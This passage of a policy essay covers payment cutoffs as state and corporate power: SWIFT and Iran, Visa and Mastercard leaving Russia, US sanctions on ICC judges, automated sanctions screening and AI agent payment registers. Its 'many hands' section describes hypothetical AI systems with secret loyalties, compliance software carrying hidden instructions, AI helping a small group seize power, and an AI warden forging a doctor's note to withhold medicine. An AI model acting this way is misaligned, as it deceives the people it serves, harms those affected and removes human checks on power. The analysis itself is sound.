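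Public sympathy helps a target withstand a payment cutoff. People who care about a publisher or a cause may send a bank transfer or learn to use Bitcoin, like the determined buyers Savage described. Journalists may take up the case, and a lawful business can sue openly. But WikiLeaks had committed supporters and worldwide publicity, and its founder said the blockade still cost it nearly all its revenue.

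The existing figures give only a very wide range for what a lawful seller would lose. Suppose the comics publisher has $1 million a year in card sales and loses access to every card. If its sales fell to a tenth, as Savage said happened to spam sellers, it would keep $100,000. If other payment methods replaced half the loss, as Bitcoin did for vDOS at first, it would keep about $500,000. Neither estimate is based on how book buyers behave. The publisher might survive on $500,000 by cutting staff, but probably not on $100,000.

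Charities may be more vulnerable than shops to payment cutoffs, because a donor whose payment fails can easily give to another charity or not give at all, while a buyer who wants a particular comic has a reason to try again. Revenue is the wrong measure of harm to an individual who loses a bank account. That harm might be a late rent payment, a missed wage or cheque-cashing fees, none of which these studies examined.

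A study designed to catch counterfeiters can't measure how often payment companies punish the wrong seller. McCoy and colleagues counted an account as closed when it stopped taking their orders. If a bank had closed an honest pharmacy's account by mistake, they would have counted that as a successful intervention. Measuring the error rate would require a random sample of closed accounts and an independent reviewer to judge whether each seller had broken the law or the network's rules.

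Researchers would also need to follow lawful sellers for a year or two after a refusal and compare them with similar sellers who kept their accounts. That would show how many found another provider, what it charged them and how many shut down. The card networks and acquirers already hold much of the necessary data, including MATCH entries and records of fines, but they have little reason to publish it.

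## How states use payment networks against people and countries abroad

States also cut off people who are not merchants. In August 2025 the United States sanctioned Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court (ICC), for authorising an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. His bank then cancelled his Visa card, according to *ICC judge urges EU to block US sanctions*.

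*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Farrell and Newman, explains how a government gains power over people and countries abroad through a shared network. Weaponized interdependence is a state's use of its authority over the network's hubs to watch others or cut them off. Scholars had mostly studied simpler kinds of pressure, such as closing a large market to foreign sellers or withholding a good that a customer can't buy elsewhere. A government with authority over a hub can interfere even with payments between two other countries that trade little with it.

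### How a network produces hubs

Farrell and Newman expected globalisation to concentrate power in a few states, partly because of research on how networks grow. Many other scholars expected it to spread power among states, with several competing hubs and fewer imbalances over time.

The standard model comes from two physicists, Barabási and Albert, in *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks* (1999). It starts with a few points. At each step a new point arrives and makes m links to existing ones, favouring those that already have many. The chance that a link goes to point i, which has k<sub>i</sub> links, is:

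Π(k<sub>i</sub>) = k<sub>i</sub> / Σ<sub>j</sub> k<sub>j</sub>

Under preferential attachment, if all the points' links add up to 40, a point with 10 links has a 25 percent chance of attracting the next one, and a point with 2 links has a 5 percent chance. This favours early arrivals, because a point that joined at step t<sub>i</sub> has on average m√(t/t<sub>i</sub>) links by step t. A point that joined at step 100 therefore has, on average, ten times as many links as one that joined at step 10,000.

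From this, Barabási and Albert derived the degree distribution, the share of points that have k links:

P(k) = 2m²/k³

Doubling k cuts the share to an eighth, a decline slow enough to leave a few points with very many links. If m is 3, the average point has 6 links, but one point in 100 has at least 30 and one in 10,000 has at least 300. If the same number of links were placed at random, fewer than one point in 100 billion would have at least 30. When Barabási and Albert let the network grow without the preference for popular points, the very highly linked points disappeared.

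Real networks match the model only roughly. The formula has an exponent of 3, but Barabási and Albert found exponents from 2.1 to 4 in the networks they examined. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) notes that researchers often treat this kind of distribution as evidence of preferential attachment, although two networks can share the distribution and differ in other ways.

Farrell and Newman's argument depends on a few points in a network having far more links than the rest, not on the exact formula, so it can still apply to payments, which fit the physicists' model only loosely. A bank that wants to exchange messages abroad joins one organisation that already connects thousands of banks, rather than choosing among those banks itself. The pull of a large network on both buyers and sellers explains the position of Visa and Mastercard better than the physicists' model does.

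### Two effects and two conditions

Farrell and Newman distinguish two things a state can do with a hub. It can watch the traffic that passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which one observer could see everybody. It can also deny others access to the hub or punish them for using it, which they call the chokepoint effect.

To use either effect, a state needs legal or physical authority over the hub and domestic institutions able to use that authority, such as an agency with the power to demand records or forbid transactions. If the hub falls under several governments, they may have to act together. A government can also have authority over a hub but lack the institutions to use it. The European Union is home to important financial hubs, but it has no equivalent of the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the US Treasury's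 sanctions office, and its members normally have to agree unanimously on sanctions.

### SWIFT and Iran

Farrell and Newman test the theory on SWIFT, which carries payment instructions between banks. European and American banks founded it near Brussels in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a rival system built by the bank now called Citibank. It sent its first message in 1977 and soon served about 500 firms in 22 countries. By 2016 SWIFT had itself become a hub that banks depended on, connecting some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carrying 6.5 billion messages a year.

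Governments first took an interest in payment networks for their records. In 1992 an international body that fights money laundering asked SWIFT for data. SWIFT refused, comparing itself to a telephone operator. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed it. SWIFT kept a copy of its records at a data centre in Virginia, which made the demand hard to resist, and it secretly supplied data for years. European politicians protested when they found out, but most governments accepted the programme once the US shared what it learned from the data.

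The first use of SWIFT as a chokepoint against Iran began with a private campaign. In January 2012 the group United Against Nuclear Iran wrote to SWIFT, accusing it of helping to finance Iran's nuclear programme. In February a US Senate committee approved language that would have allowed sanctions on SWIFT. In March the EU prohibited financial messaging for the Iranian banks on its sanctions list, and SWIFT disconnected them, including Iran's central bank.

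In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear work, and restoring its access to SWIFT was a central part of the deal. Iran's foreign minister had said that sanctions relief would determine whether the agreement succeeded or failed.

In May 2018 President Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal and threatened to penalise SWIFT if it kept serving Iranian banks. This time the EU objected and updated a law that forbids European companies from obeying certain American sanctions. SWIFT removed the main Iranian banks anyway, saying it was protecting the stability of the financial system.

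The 2012 episode fits the theory well because both governments with authority over SWIFT wanted the same thing. The 2018 episode fits less well. Farrell and Newman thought the United States might struggle to act alone against united European opposition, but it succeeded, probably because banks own SWIFT and hardly any large bank can do without access to the United States. A state with enough power over a hub's owners may therefore not need authority over the hub itself.

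### The internet as a comparison

Farrell and Newman's second case is the internet, where the United States has even more of the hubs. About 300 cables carry 97 percent of the traffic between continents, and by one estimate 70 percent of the world's web traffic passed through data centres in northern Virginia. American intelligence agencies had legal powers to collect much of this traffic and did so on a huge scale.

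The United States rarely tried to cut other countries off. It had committed to leaving online companies largely free of government control, and no agency could order them to exclude a country as the Treasury can order banks. It therefore had the panopticon effect (gathering information through the network) without the chokepoint effect (denying others access), as the theory predicts for a state that has hubs but lacks the institutions needed to exclude others. A theory based only on market size or military power would not explain the difference.

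The comparison is useful but not conclusive. American leaders also believed that an open internet served their interests, so it is hard to tell whether they were unable or unwilling to act. Farrell and Newman describe the two cases as a check on whether the theory is plausible.

### Visa and Mastercard leave Russia

Card networks meet both conditions. Visa and Mastercard are American companies, and OFAC can forbid them to serve a person or a bank.

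In March 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, American sanctions led Visa and Mastercard to stop serving several Russian banks. Those banks' cards stopped working even in Russian shops. Russia responded by creating a national processing company, owned by its central bank, and requiring every card payment within the country to pass through it, whatever the card's brand. Russia launched its own card, Mir, at the end of 2015.

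Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. On 5 March President Zelensky asked American lawmakers to have Visa and Mastercard shut off in Russia, and later that day both companies announced they would suspend business there. Visa and Mastercard cards issued by Russian banks stopped working abroad and on foreign websites, and those issued abroad stopped working in Russia. But the Russian cards still worked at home, because the national company that the government had set up after the warning of 2014 handled domestic payments.

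The suspension most affected people who needed to pay across the border. Russians who had fled the country could no longer use a Russian card to draw on their savings. Meduza, an independent Russian news site based in Latvia, lost about 30,000 donors in Russia. The Russian government had been trying to cut off Meduza's income since 2021, and the suspension, which the government's critics abroad had wanted, helped it do so.

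Western sanctions covered particular Russian banks, but no law required the networks to leave Russia altogether. Visa gave up a market that had supplied about 4 percent of its revenue. Managers may have agreed with Zelensky, feared bad publicity, or concluded that checking every payment against a growing list of sanctions was more trouble than the business was worth.

### The sanctions on the International Criminal Court

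The US government says the International Criminal Court (ICC) has no authority over Americans or Israel, which is not a member. On 6 February 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that allowed sanctions on the court's officials and those who help them. The first target was the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. By May, banks in Britain, his home country, had blocked his accounts, according to *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work* (Quell, 2025).

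According to its notices, OFAC blocked groups of International Criminal Court officials on 5 June, 20 August and 18 December 2025, each time allowing about a month to wind down existing business with them. Under the December licence, any money due to a blocked person had to go into a blocked account. On 18 August 2026 OFAC added the court's president, Tomoko Akane of Japan, to the list. By late November, 13 current and former staff were on it, according to ABC News' *Under sanctions from Washington, the International Criminal Court holds its annual meeting* (2026).

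The sanctions forbid Americans and American companies to provide services to these people or receive services from them. Guillou therefore can't use most credit cards in Europe. Expedia, an American travel company, cancelled his reservation at a hotel in France a few hours after he booked it (Corlin 2026, *US sanctions turn International Criminal Court judge’s daily life into a nightmare*). He is barred from payments in dollars, including those only converted into dollars along the way, and heise's *How a French judge was digitally cut off by the USA* reports that some non-American banks have closed accounts he held.

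The account closures go further than the American order directly requires. Another sanctioned judge, Luz del Carmen Ibáñez Carranza, said her Dutch bank cancelled her credit card because it feared losing relations with American banks, according to *Credit cards cancelled, Google accounts closed*, a February 2026 news article. Verfassungsblog (2025), a legal site, gives the same explanation for why a European bank not directly bound by the sanctions might close an account.

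Under the earlier formula for refusing a customer, even a very small risk of a penalty can justify closing an account. Suppose a bank earns €200 a year from a judge's account, and an American penalty would cost it €100 million. The bank does better to close the account unless it puts the yearly risk of a penalty below one in 500,000, and few compliance officers would promise that the risk is that low.

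On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the court itself, cutting it off from dollars and from American banks and technology companies. American firms have six months to end their dealings with it (Quell (2026), in *‘Piece by piece’*). The effects began before the deadline. The court's fund for victims reported payment delays, and one medical care project fell more than a year behind after a partner organisation withdrew over the sanctions. Amnesty International USA warned on 2 December that the court could soon lose basic banking services, and asked the EU to give the court access to the European Central Bank.

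The pressure may also be changing policy. The International Criminal Court says it will carry on as before, but some member states want to negotiate. ABC News reports that diplomats have circulated ideas such as ending the court's power to prosecute sitting heads of state. Three judges are fighting the sanctions in court, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*.

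### Europe's blocking statute

The EU could add the American order to its blocking statute, the law it used over Iran in 2018, to forbid European companies to comply with the order. The Coalition for the International Criminal Court's *Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2026) lists Belgium, France, Spain, Slovenia and the European Parliament among those who have called for this. The coalition warns that banks may stop serving the court before the six months end. In *The Clock Is Ticking*, Reboul (2026) also wants the Commission to act before the American licence expires.

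European officials have hesitated to use the statute. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, called it the "nuclear option" and said finding another way to keep the court's payments moving was "challenging", according to The Hague Insider's *The Hague races to secure ICC payments as US sanctions deadline looms* (2026). The EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, called the statute a last resort, and as of November the Commission had set no date for using it (EconoTimes' *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating* (2026)).

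Like the duty to serve discussed earlier, the statute penalizes refusal. If the bank in the example were certain to be fined €1 million for closing the judge's account, it would keep the account as long as it put the risk of an American penalty below about 1 percent, far above the earlier threshold of one in 500,000. The statute would help the court itself less, because a bank that handles a sanctioned institution's payroll may think the risk is much higher than 1 percent.

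A fine is also far from certain. In a 2021 case about an Iranian bank's telephone contract, the EU's highest court ruled that a company can generally end a contract without giving reasons, but must show that it had another reason if there is evidence that it acted because of American sanctions. Banks have many other reasons to close accounts. After 2018 most large European companies left Iran despite the statute.

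### How far a state controls the hub

Farrell and Newman named some limits of their theory. Oil has too many sellers and routes to offer one point of control. People stay with a hub only while its advantages outweigh its disadvantages, so a government that uses it against others too often gives them a reason to leave. In 2014, when Western politicians discussed whether to cut Russia off from SWIFT, President Putin said the Americans were "cutting the branch they are sitting on". Following the political scientist Daniel Drezner, Farrell and Newman thought the greater danger came from American allies. European governments already have authority over some hubs and are better placed than Russia to build new ones.

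The record since then suggests that leaving is slow. In 2019 France, Germany and Britain set up INSTEX, a company meant to let Europeans trade with Iran without using dollars. It completed one transaction, a sale of medical goods, and closed in 2023. Companies did not want to annoy the US Treasury over a small market. But a threat to European judges affects European governments more directly than a threat to trade with Iran, so INSTEX may be a poor guide to what they will do now.

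Drezner, Farrell and Newman edited *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (2021), in which other scholars respond to the idea and apply it to areas such as energy and telecommunications. One chapter presents the Russian gas company Gazprom as a case of misused interdependence. Natasha Tusikov's chapter examines internet platforms that use chokepoints themselves.

Tusikov's subject points to a gap in the 2019 article, which mostly describes companies as building hubs that governments then use. In the cases here, companies did both less and more than governments asked. SWIFT resisted requests for its data for about a decade. Visa and Mastercard left Russia without being ordered to. Banks not directly bound by the American sanctions closed some of Guillou's accounts and cancelled Ibáñez Carranza's credit card. Companies can therefore exclude people well beyond what a government's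 law requires, and the government can't easily control how far they go or exempt people it would rather help, such as Meduza's donors.

Law also helps to create the hub. *Constructing a global panopticon* (Heath 2025) identifies four legal processes that make a network usable as a weapon: herding, enclosure, legibility and jurisdictional politics. Several events in SWIFT's history seem to fit these terms. In 1997, after SWIFT had turned away the French post office, the European Commission treated it as a monopoly that had to offer open access, which brought in more institutions. Standard messages and searchable archives made the traffic easy to read, and the copy in Virginia made it subject to American subpoenas. None of these steps was meant to prepare for sanctions on Iran. Heath's account improves on the physicists' model because it helps explain which government can give a hub orders,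 whereas preferential attachment can explain only why the hub grows.

### Systems built to avoid the hubs

A new private card network struggles because buyers and sellers each wait for the other to join first. A government can require participation. Russia required public employees and pensioners to receive their salaries and pensions on Mir cards, and required larger shops to accept the cards. Brazil's central bank required every institution with more than 500,000 customer accounts to offer its instant payment system, Pix, and made Pix free for individuals.

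| System | Who runs it | Use or status | What still limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mir (Russia, 2015) | A company owned by the central bank | About a quarter of domestic card payments in 2021, more than half by the end of 2023 | Few foreign banks accept it |
| UPI (India, 2016) | A non-profit company owned by banks | More than 20 billion payments in August 2025 | Two American-owned apps handle most payments |
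| Pix (Brazil, 2020) | The central bank | About 64 billion payments in 2024 | Little use outside Brazil |
| Wero (Europe, 2024) | A company owned by European banks and payment firms | More than 40 million registered users in 2025, mostly paying other individuals | Either person's bank can refuse |
| Digital euro | The European Central Bank | Not yet issued; the bank's October 2025 plan was a pilot in 2027 and a possible launch in 2029 | Depends on EU legislation |

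UPI and Pix show that a country can replace the card networks for much of its everyday spending. UPI averaged about 645 million payments a day in August, close to what Visa handles worldwide. Both systems spread because they were cheap and fast, and neither was built mainly to resist sanctions.

Payments abroad are much harder to replace, because a government can't order another country's banks to join its network. By 2022 Russia's Mir cards worked in Turkey and several former Soviet countries. That September, OFAC warned foreign banks that new agreements with Mir's operator could expose them to sanctions, and Turkish banks stopped taking the cards within weeks. In February 2024 the United States sanctioned the operator itself, and more foreign banks withdrew. Fear of American penalties, which also led banks to turn away sanctioned judges, limited Mir's use outside Russia.

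The United States has also used a trade investigation to defend its companies' position. In July 2025 it opened one into Brazil that covered electronic payments, on the grounds that Brazil appeared to favour a service its own government had developed.

Guillou has called for a digital euro, which would help him more than Wero would. Wero moves money between bank accounts, so he would not need Visa but would still depend on a bank that may be afraid of OFAC. Under the Commission's 2023 proposal, banks would have to provide basic digital euro services to customers who asked, and most shops would have to accept the currency. The court would gain less, because the central bank's design limits how much an individual can hold and would not let businesses keep a balance. An organisation with salaries to pay would probably still need an ordinary account.

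### Who can refuse on a national system

A national payment system such as Mir or Pix moves the power to refuse payments from a foreign government to a company or central bank that answers to the state at home.

A national card scheme may add little to what the home government can already do. A state that licenses banks can order them to freeze an account on any network. In February 2022, Canada used emergency powers against protesters who had blocked roads and border crossings, and banks froze more than 200 accounts without a court order. The accounts had long been unfrozen when a federal judge ruled in 2024 that the government had been wrong to invoke the powers.

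The larger change is often in what the government can see. In July 2025, officials in the Indian state of Karnataka used UPI records to send tax demands to thousands of small traders. Some shopkeepers in Bengaluru took down their payment codes and went back to cash. Collecting unpaid tax is a legitimate aim, and officials could have sought similar records from a private card company. Even so, the shopkeepers reacted as Farrell and Newman expect countries to react when someone watches them through a hub.

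Russian courts have convicted people of financing extremism for small donations to the opposition leader Alexei Navalny's foundation, using bank records as evidence. A foreign payment network does not protect donors if their own bank reports the payment, but it can carry money to an organisation that every domestic company has to refuse. Meduza's Russian donors lost access to such networks in 2022.

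Whether a national payment system helps depends on which government the user has to fear. It would help a judge in The Hague whose own government supports her, but it would harm a dissident if it replaced the only networks her government didn't control. The best arrangement for both would be to have a national system and a foreign one, because a person would be shut out only if two governments with different interests both wanted it. Brazil and India are close to this, since Visa and Mastercard still operate in both countries. Russia had both kinds of system from 2015 until March 2022.

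Having two payment networks does not help someone without a bank account, though. If every bank in the Netherlands decided that a sanctioned judge was too risky to serve, she could not use Wero or Visa, and her government would have to require a bank to accept her as a customer or provide an account itself.

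## How automation lets fewer people control access to payment

When the United States sanctions a judge, a large bank can find the judge's accounts with software that compares every customer's name with the sanctions list and stops the accounts that match. Similar software scores card payments for fraud, searches the notes people attach to transfers, and scans sellers' websites. This software lets a company check far more customers than clerks could, and fewer people have to agree before somebody loses access to payment.

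### How the software picks people out

Name matching is the simplest method. A program compares each customer's name with every name on a list, such as OFAC's, and scores how similar they are in spelling or sound. The company chooses the minimum score that counts as a match. A high minimum misses listed people whose names have several English spellings, while a low one stops customers who share only a name with a listed person. Banks have an incentive to set the minimum low because, as Reason notes, they can get into trouble for violating sanctions unintentionally.

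Fortune (2016) reported that Noor Ahmed of New York could not get into her Venmo account because she shares her name with a 41-year-old Afghan man on OFAC's sanctions list. She sent Venmo what it asked for but still could not sign in. She went back to paying friends with cash and PayPal, which owns Venmo.

Fraud scoring can work without a list of names. Visa's models weigh more than 500 attributes of each payment and score about 300 billion payments a year, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. Visa's customers, mainly banks, decide whether to decline payments with high scores. Authorisation takes a second or two, so in practice a bank has to decide in advance which scores will make its computers decline a payment.

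A keyword filter searches the note a payer attaches to a transfer. Venmo confirmed in a blog post that certain words cause it to pause and review a payment, according to Digital Transactions' *Venmo Blogs About Security Policies After Keywords Trigger Transaction Delays*.

Banks and card companies search sellers' websites in much the same way. Cathy Beardsley, who runs Segpay, a payment facilitator for adult sites, told Reitman that banks and card companies use programs to search the sites every month for certain words, and that Segpay must then make its sellers clean up any that are found. Some adult sites also give their banks passwords so that bankers can look at everything.

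A language model can often distinguish a novel about incest from a leaflet for incest survivors, which a word search can't do, and it costs much less than a human reader. By the earlier estimate, itch.io would have had to pay people about $200,000 to read the 20,000 works it hid. If a model could read each one for five cents, reading them all would have cost $1,000, and the store might have kept most of its lawful titles visible.

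But cheap automated review also lets a company look for things it never bothered to check before. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that perfect enforcement by AI could obstruct efforts to reform the law. Some rules are bearable only because nobody applies them fully, and a company using AI could apply them to every page a seller publishes.

### Payments stopped over a word

One of Reitman's cases is an American citizen from Detroit who teaches Persian poetry online. His students wrote "Persian classes" in their Venmo notes, according to Malwarebytes' *Payment apps are watching what you say* (2026). PayPal and Venmo then froze his accounts, which EFF attributes to a very cautious reading of American sanctions on Iran. A filter that looks for the word "Persian" would flag a poetry class taught in Michigan just as it would flag an export from Iran.

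Somebody has to choose the words that a payment filter flags. CAIR-NY, a Muslim civil-rights group, complained that Venmo flagged "Persian" while notes reading "Cuba sanctions" and "North Korea food" reportedly went through, although the United States also sanctions both countries. CAIR-NY is not a neutral source, because it represents Shahana Hanif, the councilwoman whose lunch at Al Aqsa attracted Venmo's attention. But if it is right, a few employees' idea of what looks suspicious governed payments by millions of people.

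Hanif's payment eventually went through after Venmo's compliance team held it for review, according to News 12's *Kensington woman says transaction flagged on Venmo due to Islamic phrase*. Grace Meng, a New York congresswoman, wrote to the Treasury about the case, saying that Venmo had asked Hanif for a full description of the transaction (Meng, 2019). After talking with OFAC, she understood that money transfer companies could investigate such matches themselves (Meng, 2020).

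Some filters catch names that merely resemble a listed one. OFAC's list includes a "Palestinian Relief Fund", and Venmo questioned a user about a $50 payment marked "Emergency Palestinian Relief Fund". Payments to the Palestine Children's Relief Fund, a charity not on the list, also seem to have failed, according to Finextra's *Venmo cites sanctions laws over blocked payments mentioning Palestinian relief funds*.

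In 2022 PayPal refused more than a dozen ticket purchases for a festival called Queer Cinema for Palestine. Every buyer received the same email, which mentioned an unspecified "risk". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) and the festival's organiser each called PayPal, and customer service told both that the reason was the word "Palestine" in the title. The refusals began the morning after the newspaper published a story about the festival.

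People who can't see a list of forbidden words tend to avoid any word that might be on it. *Censorship Chokepoints* (Zhang and Sastry, 2025) describes this caution among users of apps that search for sensitive words. Filters on payment notes probably have a similar effect. A student who knows about the Detroit teacher can get a payment past the filter by writing "lessons" instead of "Persian classes".

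### Why most flagged customers are innocent

These cases come from people who complained, so they can't measure how often filters go wrong. But even an accurate filter produces many false alarms when it screens a very large number of legitimate payments.

Suppose a payment app has 10 million accounts, and 1,000 of them belong to people who are really violating sanctions. Its screen catches 99 percent of the violators and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of everybody else:

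- Violators flagged: 1,000 × 0.99 = 990
- Innocent customers flagged: 9,999,000 × 0.005 = 49,995

Violators make up 990 ÷ (990 + 49,995), or 1.9 percent, of flagged customers. The other 98 percent have done nothing wrong, even though the screen classifies 99.5 percent of all accounts correctly. Innocent customers make up most of the flags because they outnumber violators by 9,999 to one. For half of the flags to be correct, the screen would have to wrongly flag only about 0.01 percent of innocent customers, a fiftieth of its present rate.

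False alarms fall unevenly when the screen looks for Arabic names and the word "Persian". If all 49,995 fell on 200,000 customers whose names or notes resemble something on a list, a quarter of that group would have trouble with their accounts and hardly anybody else would notice a problem. If the false alarms were spread evenly, each innocent customer would have a one in 200 chance of a flag.

A 1.9 percent risk is also well above the 0.5 percent at which, by the earlier formula, a company drops a small seller without investigating. A company acting in its own interest may therefore close every flagged account, even though it knows that nearly all the owners are innocent.

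### What human review adds

Suppose the app instead pays reviewers $30 an hour to spend 10 minutes on each flagged account. That takes about 8,500 hours, or roughly five full-time jobs, and costs $255,000. If the reviewers judge 95 percent of the innocent customers and 95 percent of the violators correctly, about 2,500 innocent people lose their accounts instead of 50,000. About 940 violators lose theirs, 50 fewer than without review.

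The app has a limited reason to pay for this. If it earns $10 a year from a typical account, a flagged account is worth about $9.80 after allowing for the chance that the owner is a violator. At $30 an hour, that pays for just under 20 minutes of work. A case that takes longer, perhaps because staff have to write to the customer and read the answer, costs more than the account's expected profit for the year.

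A manager who wants to save money can close flagged accounts automatically or give each reviewer less time. A reviewer with one minute can see that a payment note contains "Al Aqsa" but doesn't have time to find out what Al Aqsa is. Hurried reviewers also learn that they get into trouble for clearing a violator but seldom for closing an innocent person's account.

Another AI system could do the second check cheaply. If it were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, only about 250 innocent customers would fail both checks, along with 980 violators, which is a better result than the human reviewers get in this example. But if both systems work from the same list of words, both will wrongly stop customers like the poetry teacher.

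These error rates don't measure human reviewers' ability to ask why the company has started closing the accounts of a particular charity's donors, refuse to close them, or tell a journalist.

### The many hands argument

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could let a small group seize power because the group would need fewer soldiers and officials. It describes three dangers: AI systems that are loyal to the head of an institution, systems with secret loyalties, and powerful capabilities that only a few people can use.

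The dangers that automation could pose in governments and armies have counterparts in payments. A compliance system might close any account its director named. It might contain a hidden instruction to spare one seller or block another. A single agency might have the only tools that can trace a movement's donors through millions of transfers.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) calls a "diverse and imperfectly loyal human workforce" a significant safeguard against tyranny. Anthropic makes the same point in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how its AI model should behave. The document says that power grabs have traditionally needed the "many hands" of soldiers, officials and citizens, and warns that AI systems could do their work instead.

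How many people a government needs depends on what it wants to do. The table gives rough, invented figures for three ways to act against 10,000 opponents within a week.

| Method | Who has to cooperate | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest them | Police, then guards, prosecutors and judges | 4,000 officers, in teams of four that each make ten arrests |
| Have bank staff close their accounts | Managers and clerks at many banks | 125 clerks, at half an hour per account |
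| Add them to a list that banks' software already applies | Officials who compile and approve the list | Perhaps five |

A government can choose a small group more carefully than a large one. If only a tenth of the 4,000 officers are willing, the police make 1,000 arrests instead of 10,000. But if the same share of the 50 officials who know how to change the list are willing, those five can still add every name.

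A small group also keeps secrets better. If each person who knows about an order has an independent 1 percent chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 72 percent with 125 clerks and about 5 percent with five officials.

Governments could do all this before modern AI. Ordinary software can check payments against OFAC's list, because comparing names needs no judgment. AI adds more at the earlier stage of deciding which 10,000 people to list. Reading millions of payment notes to find a movement's supporters would once have taken a large staff. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues more generally that AI dramatically reduces the cost and labour of mass surveillance.

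### Objections

**Many banks still have to comply.** Officials can add a name to a list in a minute, but they need every bank to apply it. This limits their control when no law backs the list, because each bank's lawyers can reach their own view and one of them may go to the press. The limit is weaker when the law backs the list, because every bank faces the same penalty and will probably make the same decision. A government then does not have to persuade thousands of banks separately. Some banks may even do more than the law requires, as the judges of the International Criminal Court found. A government can also go to the card networks, which can stop card payments at every bank.

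**Courts and employees can resist, but only to a limited extent.** A judge can order a bank to reopen an account, but courts tend to act late, as they did over the protesters' frozen accounts in Canada. Programmers can refuse to install a list only if they know what it is for, and a file of terrorists' names looks much the same as a file of trade unionists' names.

Fear of prison or a lawsuit can also deter officials from carrying out an unlawful order, but O'Keefe and colleagues point out that an AI agent has no such fear. They imagine a prisoner whose eyesight is permanently damaged because an AI warden forged a doctor's note to withhold his medicine. If the state has strong immunity from lawsuits, the prisoner could have sued a human warden but would have nobody to sue for what the software did. This gap is smaller in private banking, because the customer can still sue the bank. It might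 matter more if a central bank ran the payment system and had similar immunity.

The evidence favours the objection that clerks seldom refused demands even before automation. Internet providers rarely contested Pennsylvania's blocking demands, and payment companies dropped WikiLeaks without a court order. If clerks nearly always obey, replacing them with software removes a safeguard that hardly worked.

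Counting refusals may understate how much clerks restrain officials, because officials who expect trouble may never give the order, and staff who dislike an order can work slowly, make exceptions or talk about it. O'Keefe and colleagues argue for this human safeguard but do not measure it, and it probably varies a great deal. It was probably always weaker in banks than in armies, because a clerk who closes an account sees only a reference number, while a soldier facing a crowd can see what obeying would do.

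**Cutting off payments is not enough to keep a government in power.** A government that controls every bank account still needs police or soldiers when a crowd surrounds the parliament. People who are cut off can use cash, borrow from relatives or pay through friends. The method also becomes harder to use against more people, because shops lose customers and employers can't pay their staff. Excluding 10,000 people in a country of 50 million would barely affect trade, but excluding 5 million would damage the economy the government depends on.

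Payment exclusion can weaken an opposition long before anyone uses soldiers against it. A party that can't collect donations prints fewer leaflets, and a union without a strike fund has shorter strikes. Hadshar has since described how power could concentrate without a coup. As Qureshi summarises her view, elections, laws and the threat of strikes could formally remain but stop having much effect once the powerful no longer need people's labour. *Extreme power concentration*, an online essay that surveys the subject, similarly argues that people lose leverage when nobody needs their work.

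That larger change depends on AI replacing most workers, and blocking a list of bank accounts could not bring it about. A government that still needs its citizens' work has a reason to let most of them earn and spend. Control of payments is therefore more useful for targeting a few thousand organisers than for ruling everybody else.

The people in control could also work for private companies rather than the government. *Superintelligence and Law* raises the possibility that companies that develop AI agents could direct them to enforce or ignore laws as suits their business. A payment company could do the same with its own rules. An exception for a valuable customer, like the one Visa is accused of making for MindGeek, would be easier to keep secret if it required only one line of code rather than a compliance department's help.

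### Payments by AI agents

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for a user, such as finding a product and buying it. Card networks have begun deciding which agents may pay. Under Mastercard's Agent Pay programme, launched in April 2025, an agent must be registered with the network and verified before it can make payments for its users. Mastercard states in its documentation that "only registered agents can transact", according to PPC Land's *Mastercard bets future payments run through AI agents instead of people*.

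Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. It works in three steps:

1. Visa vets an agent and gives it a digital key for signing messages.
2. When the agent visits a shop's website, it sends a signed message with its purpose, whether the customer already has an account there and, if necessary, payment details.
3. The shop, or a company that runs its website, checks the signature against Visa's register of approved agents.

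For this check, the agent signs with a secret key and the shop verifies the signature with the matching public key, as Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains. A fraudster who copies the public key can't use it to sign.

Shops need a way to tell honest agents from malicious bots. In *From bot to buyer*, Forestell (2025), Visa's chief product and strategy officer, explains that shops have spent decades tuning their fraud systems to stop visitors that do not behave like humans, so those systems often block honest agents. Forestell also reports that malicious transactions started by bots rose 25 percent in six months, and 40 percent in the United States.

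The register nevertheless gives Visa a new power to refuse shopping agents. If Visa removed an agent with 5 million users, none of them could use it at shops that require Visa's approval, whichever bank issued their cards. VentureBeat suggests that Visa could come under pressure to block agents from competitors or politically controversial groups. Visa would not tell VentureBeat how many agents it had approved or how long vetting usually took, and the executive interviewed did not give the criteria for approval.

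For now, removal would mostly be an inconvenience, because the user could still visit the shop and type in a card number. Visa's protocol also leaves the final check to the shop, which could presumably serve an unregistered agent. Mastercard's scheme seems stricter. Both schemes would matter more if most people shopped through agents and most shops turned away unregistered ones.

Google and other companies are developing their own standards, so no single register controls the market. Visa says it wants the systems to be compatible, which would save shops a lot of work. But if the registers' operators also told each other which agents they had removed, as acquirers do with terminated sellers through the MATCH list, an agent removed from one register could be removed from all of them.

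The agent's developer can also refuse purchases. It could program the agent not to buy adult comics, perhaps because it fears losing its registration. The comics publisher would then lose sales even though no bank or card network had declined a payment. The publisher has no contract with the developer and might never find out about the restriction.

Mastercard has also worked with Google on Verifiable Intent, a way to prove what a user told an agent to do. Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, presents it as a way to establish whether an agent did exactly what the user asked and nothing more. It creates a tamper-resistant record of what the user authorised, according to PPC Land's *Mastercard and Google's new trust layer*. All parties can consult the record in a dispute, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*.

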